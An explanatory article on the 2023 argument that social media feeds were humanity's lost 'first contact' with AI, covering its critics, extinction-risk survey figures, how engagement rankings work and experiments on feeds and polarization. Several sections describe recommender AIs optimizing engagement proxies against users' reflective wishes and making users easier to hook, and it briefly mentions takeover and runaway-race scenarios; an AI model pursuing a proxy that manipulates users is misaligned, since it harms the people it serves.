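# The argument that social media was humanity's lost "first contact" with AI

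## What Harris and Raskin argued in 2023, and how it was received

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made the "first contact" argument in March 2023. They argued that the software that ranks social media posts was the first AI most of humanity dealt with, that this encounter went badly, and that chatbots and other generative AI had begun a second encounter on similar terms. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns for changes in how technology companies design and sell their products.

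Harris and Raskin were already known as critics of social media. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google, according to The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), and was later the main subject of *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which Raskin also appeared. Raskin has also worked since 2017 on using AI to decode animal communication, so the pair did not start out opposed to AI in general.

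Harris and Raskin made their case in a slide talk called "The AI Dilemma". The Center for Humane Technology presented it to heads of institutions and large media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The San Francisco talk was recorded on 9 March 2023. According to the Center, people inside AI companies had told it they were worried about how fast their employers were releasing products, and the talk explained those worries in a way outsiders could follow.

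Two weeks later, on 24 March, Harris and Raskin brought the claim to a much larger public in a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote: "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost." They called large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the "second contact". In the talk, Harris and Raskin had distinguished the two as contact with curation AI, which selects from what people have made, and contact with creation AI, which makes new content.

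### The argument step by step

Put in order, the talk and the essay make this case:

1. Social media feeds run on AI. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees, predicts what will keep that user scrolling.
2. Engineers told these systems to maximize engagement, meaning measurable activity such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time.
3. Harms followed that nobody intended. The talk's list includes addiction, shorter attention spans, the sexualization of children, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy.
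4. Public debate saw the benefits, such as giving people a voice and helping small businesses find customers, and it saw the harms one at a time. It missed the companies' race for attention, which in the speakers' view produced all of the harms together.
5. Institutions came to depend on social media before anyone acted. Journalists need it to be read, politicians need it to campaign, and a teenager without an account is left out. Harris and Raskin call this dependence "entanglement" and blame it for the failure to fix anything since.
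6. Language models are now entering society through a similar race between companies.
7. Companies should therefore slow the public release of these models while society can still choose, before entanglement sets in again.

Harris and Raskin thought the promises about social media were true, as were those about generative AI (faster work, new medicines, help with the climate). But they argued that lists of benefits and harms leave out the underlying competition. They described tackling addiction one year and disinformation the next as playing "whack-a-mole."

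Much of the argument depends on the third step, but the talk and the essay both cover it briefly. The talk only lists the harms. The essay links to two Wall Street Journal reports on Facebook's internal documents and to a poll on how many Republicans doubted the 2020 election result, but such a poll cannot show what caused the doubt.

In the talk, Harris and Raskin acknowledged a large difference between feeds and language models. Feeds were optimized for engagement, but the speakers described the new models as not optimizing for anything in particular. Since chatbots and feeds don't share a goal, the parallel has to rest on how the companies behave and on a prediction about where their competition leads, which the speakers called a "race to intimacy".

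### Three rules and a race

Harris and Raskin derive that behavior from three rules of technology. First, whoever invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to be forgotten until computers could remember people forever, and Louis Brandeis worked out a right to privacy only in response to mass-produced cameras. Second, if the technology confers power, it starts a race. Third, if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy.

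The mechanism is familiar from game theory. Suppose a company thinks its chatbot needs another year of testing. If it waits, its rivals gain the users and revenue, and the public gets untested chatbots anyway. So the company releases its chatbot, and so do the others, even if all of them would have preferred a slower schedule. On this account, the problem comes from competition rather than bad intentions, and one scrupulous company cannot fix it.

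Harris and Raskin gave examples that were only days old. Microsoft was adding its chatbot to the Windows 11 taskbar, and Snapchat had just pinned one to the top of its users' chat lists. When one of them, posing as a 13-year-old, told Snapchat's chatbot about a planned trip with a new acquaintance 18 years older, it responded encouragingly. They also said that Facebook had taken four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT had taken two months.

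In 2023 Harris and Raskin described the AI race mainly as a competition for customers. They said they were not there to talk about an "AGI apocalypse", in which AI outsmarts people in every domain, improves itself and causes disaster by carrying out a careless wish, though they called it a real concern. Raskin has since given that concern much more weight. In *The race no one can win*, a 2026 Masters of Scale interview, he described a race to automate coding whose winner may gain a runaway lead and, with it, military dominance. The 2023 talk had already raised the underlying idea that AI helps build stronger AI, whereas nuclear weapons do not build stronger nuclear weapons.

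### What they asked for

Harris and Raskin's main proposal was to selectively slow public deployment while letting research continue. They wanted AI companies to bear the same burden of proof as makers of aircraft and drugs, who have to show that a product is safe before the public gets it. They compared releasing a model to the public with testing a nuclear bomb above ground, which governments once did and then agreed to stop.

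They also passed on two ideas from people they had consulted. The first was a know-your-customer rule, borrowed from banking, that would require developers to establish who is getting access to a new model. The second was to make developers pay for the damage if their models leak and cause harm, as a parent pays for what a child breaks in a supermarket. A leak at Facebook had prompted both ideas. The company shared a model with researchers through a perfunctory form, and within days the model was on the forum 4chan. Liability fits the race argument especially well because it makes haste expensive for every competitor at once.

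They also wanted a televised discussion between the heads of the labs and safety experts. Their model was *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched. The network followed the film with a live panel that included Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan.

The obvious objection to slowing down was competition from China. Harris and Raskin replied that China was a fast follower that built on openly released American models, that its government distrusted chatbots it could not censor, and that slower American releases would therefore slow China too. Harari and colleagues added that uncontrolled deployment could itself make the West lose. The argument that slower American releases would slow China has dated, because by late 2026 the best openly released models were Chinese, and an American company that holds back its own models no longer denies Chinese developers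 a starting point.

### The audience and the critics

More than a hundred leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business came to the talk's New York showing, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*. The recording had 1.6 million views on YouTube by 11 May 2023. The Center later put the figure at 3.6 million on its page about *The AI Dilemma*, where it also claimed that the talk had led to briefings for governors and had encouraged safety teams inside the labs to push harder.

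Some of the journalists in the New York audience were not persuaded. Steven Levy of Wired responded with "How to Start an AI Panic". The Daily Beast called the article scathing and said it likened the tone to that of *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s film about the horrors of marijuana. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic called the essay "bananas", though his colleague Anne Applebaum was among those who shared it approvingly.

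The fullest attack came in April 2023 from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book on the backlash against technology companies. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt accused Harris and Raskin of running the same moral panic twice. Weiss-Blatt wrote that both times they portrayed software as a monster with godlike powers (the talk calls language models "Golems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore) and stated as fact that the technology caused the harm, although research was inconclusive and other causes were at work. *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023), a summary on Weiss-Blatt's blog, adds that the talk distracts people from the real issues, which the Techdirt article lists as deepfakes, bias, cybersecurity and a lack of transparency.

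The complaint about causation is serious, and only the evidence on social media can settle it. The complaint about distraction is weaker than it looks, because much of the talk covers several of the harms Weiss-Blatt wanted people to worry about: voice cloning from three seconds of audio, fake identity documents, automated scams and code that exploits security flaws. The extinction statistic does distract from these harms, and Harris and Raskin used it at the start of the talk and again near the end, even though they had distanced themselves from talk of an apocalypse.

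Harris and Raskin answered their critics in May in the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), a podcast episode on five supposed myths. Some people said that AI would do more good than harm, and they replied that a broken society could not make use of AI's solutions. Others claimed that only wide release can make a product safe. Harris and Raskin replied that trying a system out on real people differs from building it straight into infrastructure that the economy then relies on. They also repeated their argument about China. They told people who worried mainly about criminals that ordinary use by ordinary businesses was the larger danger, a lesson they had drawn from social media feeds.

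They also rejected the idea that AI is "just a tool", arguing that anyone could give GPT-4 a goal and have it make and carry out a plan. That overstated what GPT-4 could reliably do, but it is an ordinary description of AI agents at the end of 2026. None of the five answers addresses the criticism that the speakers had assumed causation, and the dispute has changed little since. When Harris said he hoped a 2026 film, *The AI Doc*, would do for AI what *The Social Dilemma* had done for social media, Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) treated his endorsement as a warning sign.

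### "Half of AI researchers"

The talk and the essay both cited the statistic that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. Both compared this to boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it give it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two big machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied. To keep the questionnaire short, it gave many questions only to random subsets of respondents, and 162 people answered the question about losing control. Of those, 81 put the chance at 10 percent or more, a count that Techdirt credits to Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute.

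The fraction was right, since 81 is exactly half of 162. Weiss-Blatt still called the claim false, because 81 people are not half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members, and The Daily Beast pointed out that only 3 percent of those contacted had answered "at all". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that most respondents never saw any given question, and that 96 percent of those who saw a typical one in the 2023 round answered it. The Daily Beast's wording therefore wrongly suggests that people skipped the question. A random 162 is a small but usable sample, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way for estimating what all 738 respondents would have said.

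The essay is harder to defend than the talk. It described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but they were people who had published conference papers, and some were students. It also attributed the risk to "future A.I. systems" in general. AI Impacts had put a question in nearly those words to another 149 people, and their median answer was 5 percent, so fewer than half of them can have said 10 percent or more. A third question would have supported the essay better. It went to all respondents and asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example, and 48 percent gave at least 10 percent. In an NBC interview that a forum post titled *Video Link* partly transcribes, the presenter Lester Holt used the safer wording "nearly half" when he cited Raskin's figure.

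In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues tested the result with a larger survey, answered by 2,778 researchers from six publication venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| What respondents put a probability on | 2022: answers, median, share at 10% or more | 2023: answers, median, share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162, 10%, 50% | 661, 10%, 51% |
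| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149, 5%, under 50% | 1,321, 5%, 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 41% |
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad" | 559, 5%, 48% | 2,704, 5%, 38% |

The finding held up with four times as many answers to the exact question Harris and Raskin quoted. That wording also yields the highest number. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction by AI overall, yet respondents gave it the higher median in both years. In 2022 AI Impacts could attribute this to noise. After it happened again with 661 and 1,321 answers, the better explanation is that people give higher numbers when a question uses a vivid, specific phrase. Their answers are rough expressions of worry and are hard to see as measured probabilities.

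Weiss-Blatt had taken the lack of a peer-reviewed publication as a sign of poor quality, but a peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in October 2025 and covers both surveys. It is still partly unclear how far the choice to reply skewed the results, since the response rates were 17 and 15 percent. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organizers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that junior people and people with a point to make were the most likely to respond. AI Impacts has a decent answer to the suspicion that worried researchers inflated the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5 percent median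 as everyone else.

Aircraft engineers base their estimates on crash records and test data, whereas the AI researchers in the airplane comparison were guessing about machines that did not exist. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The same respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey. An error that large doesn't show whether the extinction figures are too high or too low, but it is a good reason not to treat them like an engineer's estimate of a failure rate.

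The worry persists among people who build the systems. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 percent. Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Weiss-Blatt had earlier suspected a campaign group of similar fear marketing.

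### The senator and the chemistry

In late March 2023 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, tweeted that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to learn advanced chemistry, but that it "decided to teach itself" and then offered the knowledge to anyone who asked. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* traced the claim, through an unnamed source, to the Center's presentation. The tweet closely matches the presentation, in which the speakers said that models "silently taught themselves" research-grade chemistry, that ChatGPT outdid many systems trained for the purpose, and that this came to light only after 100 million people had access to it.

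Melanie Mitchell replied to Murphy that every sentence of his statement was incorrect. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell (2023) explained that a chatbot contains no agent that decides to learn something. Developers train it to model text, and its training text included plenty of chemistry. Murphy answered that "teach itself" was shorthand and that critics were shaming politicians over terminology to keep them from regulating.

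Mitchell was right about the mechanism, and the word "decided" matters because it shifts responsibility from the company that chose the training data to the product. But part of the talk's point still holds. A developer can include chemistry texts in the training data without intending to build a chemistry assistant, and may not know how good the model is at chemistry until somebody checks.

The commentary around the exchange has held up less well than the correction. The Daily Beast told readers that ChatGPT was a predictive text bot like the one on a phone and could not teach itself "really anything at all". In the same post, Mitchell declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, partly because it asserted that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" on evidence that outsiders could not check. That was a fair objection to the evidence at the time. After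 the mathematics of 2026, the phone keyboard is no longer a useful comparison, and few would now dispute the letter's assertion.

Senator Murphy and Mitchell, the researcher, were closer on policy than their exchange suggests. Mitchell wanted companies to disclose how they train their models and wanted outsiders to test those models. She was annoyed at being accused of obstructing regulation, because she and many of Murphy's other critics favored the transparency and accountability he was asking for.

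## How a feed that maximizes engagement can work against its users

Harris and Raskin said little about how a system built to predict clicks could cause the harms they listed. The Knight First Amendment Institute published Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* on 9 March 2023, the day of their recorded talk. Narayanan, a computer scientist, argued that outsiders can understand these systems about as well as they understand cars, even if companies keep many of the details to themselves.

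### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

When someone opens an app, there are far more posts available than anyone could read. The recommender system deals with them roughly like this:

1. A fast, rough filter cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates.
2. For each candidate, a machine-learned model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The estimate rests mostly on how similar users reacted to similar posts.
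3. A formula turns the estimates into a single number: score = sum of (weight × predicted probability). People at the company choose the weights.
4. The app shows the highest-scoring posts first, with adjustments such as a limit on posts from the same account.
5. The app records what the user does, and those records become training data for the next version of the model.

According to Narayanan, the hundreds of psychologists at social media companies help design the apps, but little of their knowledge goes into the ranking, which is based on patterns in past behavior. The ranking is also poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5 in 100. But across millions of people, the predictions are good enough to identify what will spread.

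A feed's ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of engagement. In Facebook's 2018 formula, revealed in leaked documents, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Twitter published its code in 2023, and Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in a readme file. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a reply was then worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. Twitter soon revised the file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile, which made a reply worth 27 likes. Users had some say too. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, Narayanan noted that predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested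 in this tweet", also carried a high weight.

X, formerly Twitter, now makes the predictions with a model based on Grok, its sister company's chatbot. The final score is still a weighted sum, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

A formula like this can easily rank the wrong post first. The example below uses Twitter's revised weights from 2023. All the other numbers are invented, and the probabilities are well above real ones to keep the arithmetic readable. The example compares a post that mocks the user's political party with one that explains how to get a rental deposit back.

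| | Weight | Post mocking the user's party | Post on rental deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 2% | 12% |
| Chance of a retweet | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 13.5 | 6% | 1% |
| Chance of a profile click | 12 | 1% | 2% |
| **Engagement score** | | **0.95** | **0.475** |
| User's considered rating, from −1 to 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Score with the rating added** | | **0.45** | **1.275** |

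The post on deposits attracts six times as many likes and four times as many retweets as the mocking post, but the mocking post scores twice as high because replies alone give it 0.81 points. The order reverses once the formula includes the user's rating of each post on reflection. Any weight above about 0.37 is enough to reverse it, so the rating doesn't need a weight of 1.

A real platform would also have to predict the rating, since the user hasn't seen the post yet, and it would have little data for this because people click constantly but rarely answer surveys. In 2016, YouTube's researchers gave the scarcity of explicit feedback as their reason for training on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks. Platforms do make some use of surveys, though engagement still dominates. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll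 and colleagues, 2025) cites a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already feed predicted survey answers into their rankings and that this can make users more likely to stay.

### When a proxy is bound to backfire

Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable target used in place of what someone wants. The company wants revenue over many years and users who are glad to come back, but the software can't use either of these to choose which of two posts to show. It can use clicks, because each click is recorded immediately and is tied to a particular post.

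Companies know that their proxies are flawed, and they keep replacing them. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by clicks, which filled the site with sexualized thumbnails, so it switched to watch time. Facebook's 2018 formula was meant to favor friends and family over brands, but it boosted posts that provoked outrage instead. In 2020 the company cut the weight of a reshare in the formula to 1.5 but left the weight of comments high, which Narayanan suspects again rewarded divisive posts.

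Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such a proxy is certain to do damage. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. A machine receives a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can raise one feature only by lowering another.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustrations is a feed whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of interactions, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. An equal split gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If the machine maximizes only revenue and quality, those two end up at about 7.1 each. The other two fall to zero, if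 zero is the lowest they can go, and the total drops to about 14. In the researchers' simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

Their general theorem is harsher. Name any level of utility, however low, and the machine will eventually push the person down to it or below, provided that:

- the proxy leaves out at least one thing the person values, never changes, and rises with everything it does mention;
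- the machine pushes the proxy as high as it will go;
- moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person (in mathematical terms, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set), which typically happens when each feature brings diminishing returns;
- some neglected feature can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

Real feeds don't meet all of these conditions. Companies revise their weights, and no feed has reached the maximum possible number of clicks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person who keeps updating the proxy can gain steadily, as long as the machine moves slowly compared with the updates and wastes nothing it takes from the neglected features. So the theorem shows how a target that seems harmless can do harm, and why early success with it doesn't mean it is safe. But it can't establish whether Facebook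 or X has passed the point where the harm outweighs the benefit.

### Feeds that change what they measure

This model leaves out the effects of retraining. Each new version of the ranking system learns from records of a feed that an earlier version arranged, so the records partly capture reactions that the feed provoked. Someone who argues with one infuriating post is shown more of them and argues more, and the records soon suggest that they love infuriating posts.

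A feed can also change its users. Platforms mix in unfamiliar material to find out what else a user might like, and Narayanan notes that this may give the user new interests. An interest in jazz would be harmless, but platforms can't tell from engagement data whether the feed discovered a taste or created it. If engineers train a system to raise engagement over months, it will score better by making its users easier to hook, whether or not anyone intended that.

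There is experimental evidence that a feed can keep influencing users after they stop using it. Researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the effect persisted after people went back to the chronological feed. The likely reason, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a set of notes on Fabio Giglietto's site, is that users kept following the new accounts they had followed because of the algorithm. The algorithm therefore helped shape users' lists of followed accounts, which researchers often treat as the users' own free choices.

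### What users want and what they get

Milli and colleagues tested directly whether people want what an engagement ranking gives them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

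Overall, the engagement ranking did slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but on political tweets it did worse, by 0.18. The political tweets it selected were much angrier than those in the chronological set, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier after reading them. The overall result doesn't support the popular idea that people can't stop reading a feed they can't stand, though the political result gives it modest support.

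Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's tweets by that person's answers. Anger and partisan hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other party and attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, people's considered wishes can also be partisan, so a feed that followed them would not necessarily be good for politics.

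Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, studied values rather than individual tweets. They had a language model score posts from people's own X feeds on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In the first experiment, 141 people compared two unlabeled versions of their feed, and in 76 percent of trials they correctly identified the one ranked by a value they held. In the second, 250 people set the values themselves with sliders, and the success rate fell to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the resulting order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

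The correlation of 0.06 suggests that X ranks posts without regard to these values, since any two lists sorted by unrelated criteria will correlate at about zero. It doesn't show that the ranking works against them. Every post had already passed X's engagement filter before anyone adjusted a slider, so testing that would require comparing the posts X showed with what it could have shown instead.

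Several of the same researchers made that comparison in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS. They collected the "For You" feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, along with posts from the accounts those users followed. The values in the followed accounts' posts correlated moderately with users' own values (0.30 on average), while the values that the ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15). Most of the mismatch was among Democrats (−0.23). The correlation was close to zero among Republicans (−0.04) and slightly positive for them in a replication. Members of both parties believed the feed fit their values better than it did.

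Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies help explain why X's feed can work against its users' values. People liked and reposted things that fit their values, but the posts they replied to fit much less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, but X's published code gave them up to 27 times the weight of a like, so a ranking trained on this behavior would treat arguing with a post as a sign of wanting more like it. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally, and it rests on 961 actions by 149 people. Stanford HAI, part of the researchers' own university, overstated the finding in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which said that users engage more with content they disagree with, although the likes and reposts in the study point the other way.

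Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the feed no longer favors replies as it once did. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a statement in which Bier said the company knew that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. It had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is an insider's claim about a newer feed than the one the researchers measured, so Bier and the researchers could both be right. If Bier is right, the weight the company had given to predicted replies caused a large part of the problem.

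### Misaligned with whom?

Whether a feed is misaligned depends on whose goals it is meant to serve. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual definition, in which an AI system is aligned if it acts on the values of the principal it works for. According to the paper, a feed should serve the goals of its users, its designers and society as a whole. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, who both worked on the paper, had already proposed in 2019 that people worried about AI alignment should work on recommender systems, four years before the "first contact" argument appeared.

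If the principal is the company, it is much less obvious that anything went wrong. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users and trained a model to recognize posts that were "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. This was a business decision rather than a software failure. Milli and colleagues point to the reason, which is that companies funded by advertising profit from the time people spend on their platforms. The newsletter jasmi.news says more bluntly that platforms are happy to satisfy users' simple desires and that "addictive" is a synonym of "sticky". For critics who think this way, the phrase "misaligned AI" shifts the blame from executives to software, much as the word "decided" did in Senator Murphy's tweet about chemistry.

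Plenty of people in AI describe recommendation algorithms as misaligned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call recommendation systems perhaps the clearest case of harm from a misspecified goal. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, one of the companies Harris and Raskin were warning about. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI", because they identify people's short-term preferences and exploit something in the brain that overrides the long-term ones. In a tweet quoted by jasmi.news, he called them "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", which is very nearly Harris and Raskin's claim.

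Altman's test is the user's long-term preference, a sensible standard that is hard to apply. His later principles for OpenAI's own feed app included helping users reach their goals, and also helping anyone who truly just wants to "doom scroll and be angry". Following them requires knowing what the user truly wants, and clicks are a bad way to find out. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their past month on the app, giving them time to think it over, and then asking how happy they are with it.

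The critics' account also has a gap, because an engagement feed can hurt the company that runs it too. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) found that people were more likely to choose recommendations that matched what they actually wanted than ones that matched what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company in that position has chosen its target badly, and better measurement would help both the company and its users.

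Facebook had already measured the trade-off involved in its "bad for the world" model, so better measurement would not have resolved it. The company's interests conflicted with its users' interests, and an AI that followed its owner's wishes perfectly would not have changed that. Harris and Raskin are closer to their critics on this point than their slogan suggests, because they blame the race between companies. "Misaligned AI" fairly describes a feed that overrides what its users want on reflection, but it leaves out the competition that, in their argument, keeps the feed that way.

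Society is the hardest of the three parties to serve, even for a company that wants to. Platforms judge a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Narayanan points out that this only works if one user's behavior doesn't affect another's. If a new ranking formula damages an election, the damage affects both groups, so the test shows no difference between them.

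## Did society lose? The evidence on feeds and harm

"Humanity lost" combines three claims: that serious harm occurred, that the ranking algorithm caused it rather than social media in general or other changes in the same years, and that society could not put things right afterwards because it had become entangled with social media. A person can accept one of these and reject the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

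### What feeds do to people's politics

Experiments on individual users can show whether a feed changes the politics of the person reading it.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election campaign. The researchers replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with chronological ones. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment on X run without a platform's help. The researchers' browser extension used a language model to check political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. For one group, the extension moved posts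 with at least four of these signs down the feed. For another, it inserted extra posts of this kind.

In their seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic "For You" feed and others in the opposite direction.

| Experiment | Participants, with comparison group | Change to the feed | Feelings toward the other party (0 to 100 degrees) | Political opinions |
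|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | 23,391 and 21,373 | Algorithm off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 7 days | 727 | 91% less exposure to hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer | Not reported |
| The same | 529 | 23% more exposure to hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder | Not reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 7 weeks | 1,206 | Algorithm on | No detectable change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
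| The same | 3,759 | Algorithm off | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small but easy to see in the answers to individual questions. Of the people who switched to X's algorithm, 25 percent found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, positively.

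Piccardi and colleagues equate their two-degree shifts with about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. That comparison makes the result seem stronger than it is. The national rise has lasted for decades, whereas they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. By then, the changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had already disappeared. Given the margin of error, the warming effect could also be anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees.

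The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different things, and turning an algorithm off is not the reverse of turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from switching X's algorithm off, and neither did the researchers who studied Facebook and Instagram. Both results could be explained by the accounts that users keep following. This explanation is weakened by the fact that only 24 percent of participants in the X study had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and people who choose to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently from everyone else.

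A chronological feed also changes several things at once. In 2020 it increased the political and untrustworthy content people saw on both platforms but reduced uncivil content on Facebook, and those changes could partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, made a drastic change to only one kind of content.

Results also depend on what a study asks about. Researchers at the University of St.Gallen, where part of the X study took place, suggest that views on current issues change faster than party loyalties, which may take more than a few weeks to change.

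A separate criticism of the 2020 study is that Meta had emergency measures against election misinformation in force for part of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues calculated in Science in 2024 that these measures cut the share of misinformation in feeds by at least 24 percent. If so, the study compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. David Garcia had argued more generally in a 2023 Nature commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that the 2020 experiments exposed the limits of changing feeds as a way to depolarize people.

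So a feed can move political opinions, and hostile posts can make people feel slightly colder toward the other party. But the evidence that ranking itself made Americans dislike each other is thin. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, which counts against the theory that ranking for clicks promotes hostility. The angrier political tweets in Milli and colleagues' study give that theory some support, though anger isn't the same as hostility to democracy.

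### YouTube's rabbit holes

Harris and Raskin also blamed recommendations for "rabbit holes", in which each video leads to a more extreme one. Researchers have looked for these on YouTube with automated accounts. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) used 100,000 such accounts, trained to imitate viewers of different political leanings. The recommendations matched each account's politics, especially on the right. Problematic channels turned up more often the longer an account followed the recommendations, but they remained a small share of the total.

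But automated accounts click on whatever researchers program them to click on. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) instead tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans. A small group who already held strong racial or gender resentments accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels. They usually arrived through subscriptions or links on other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who did not already subscribe to similar ones.

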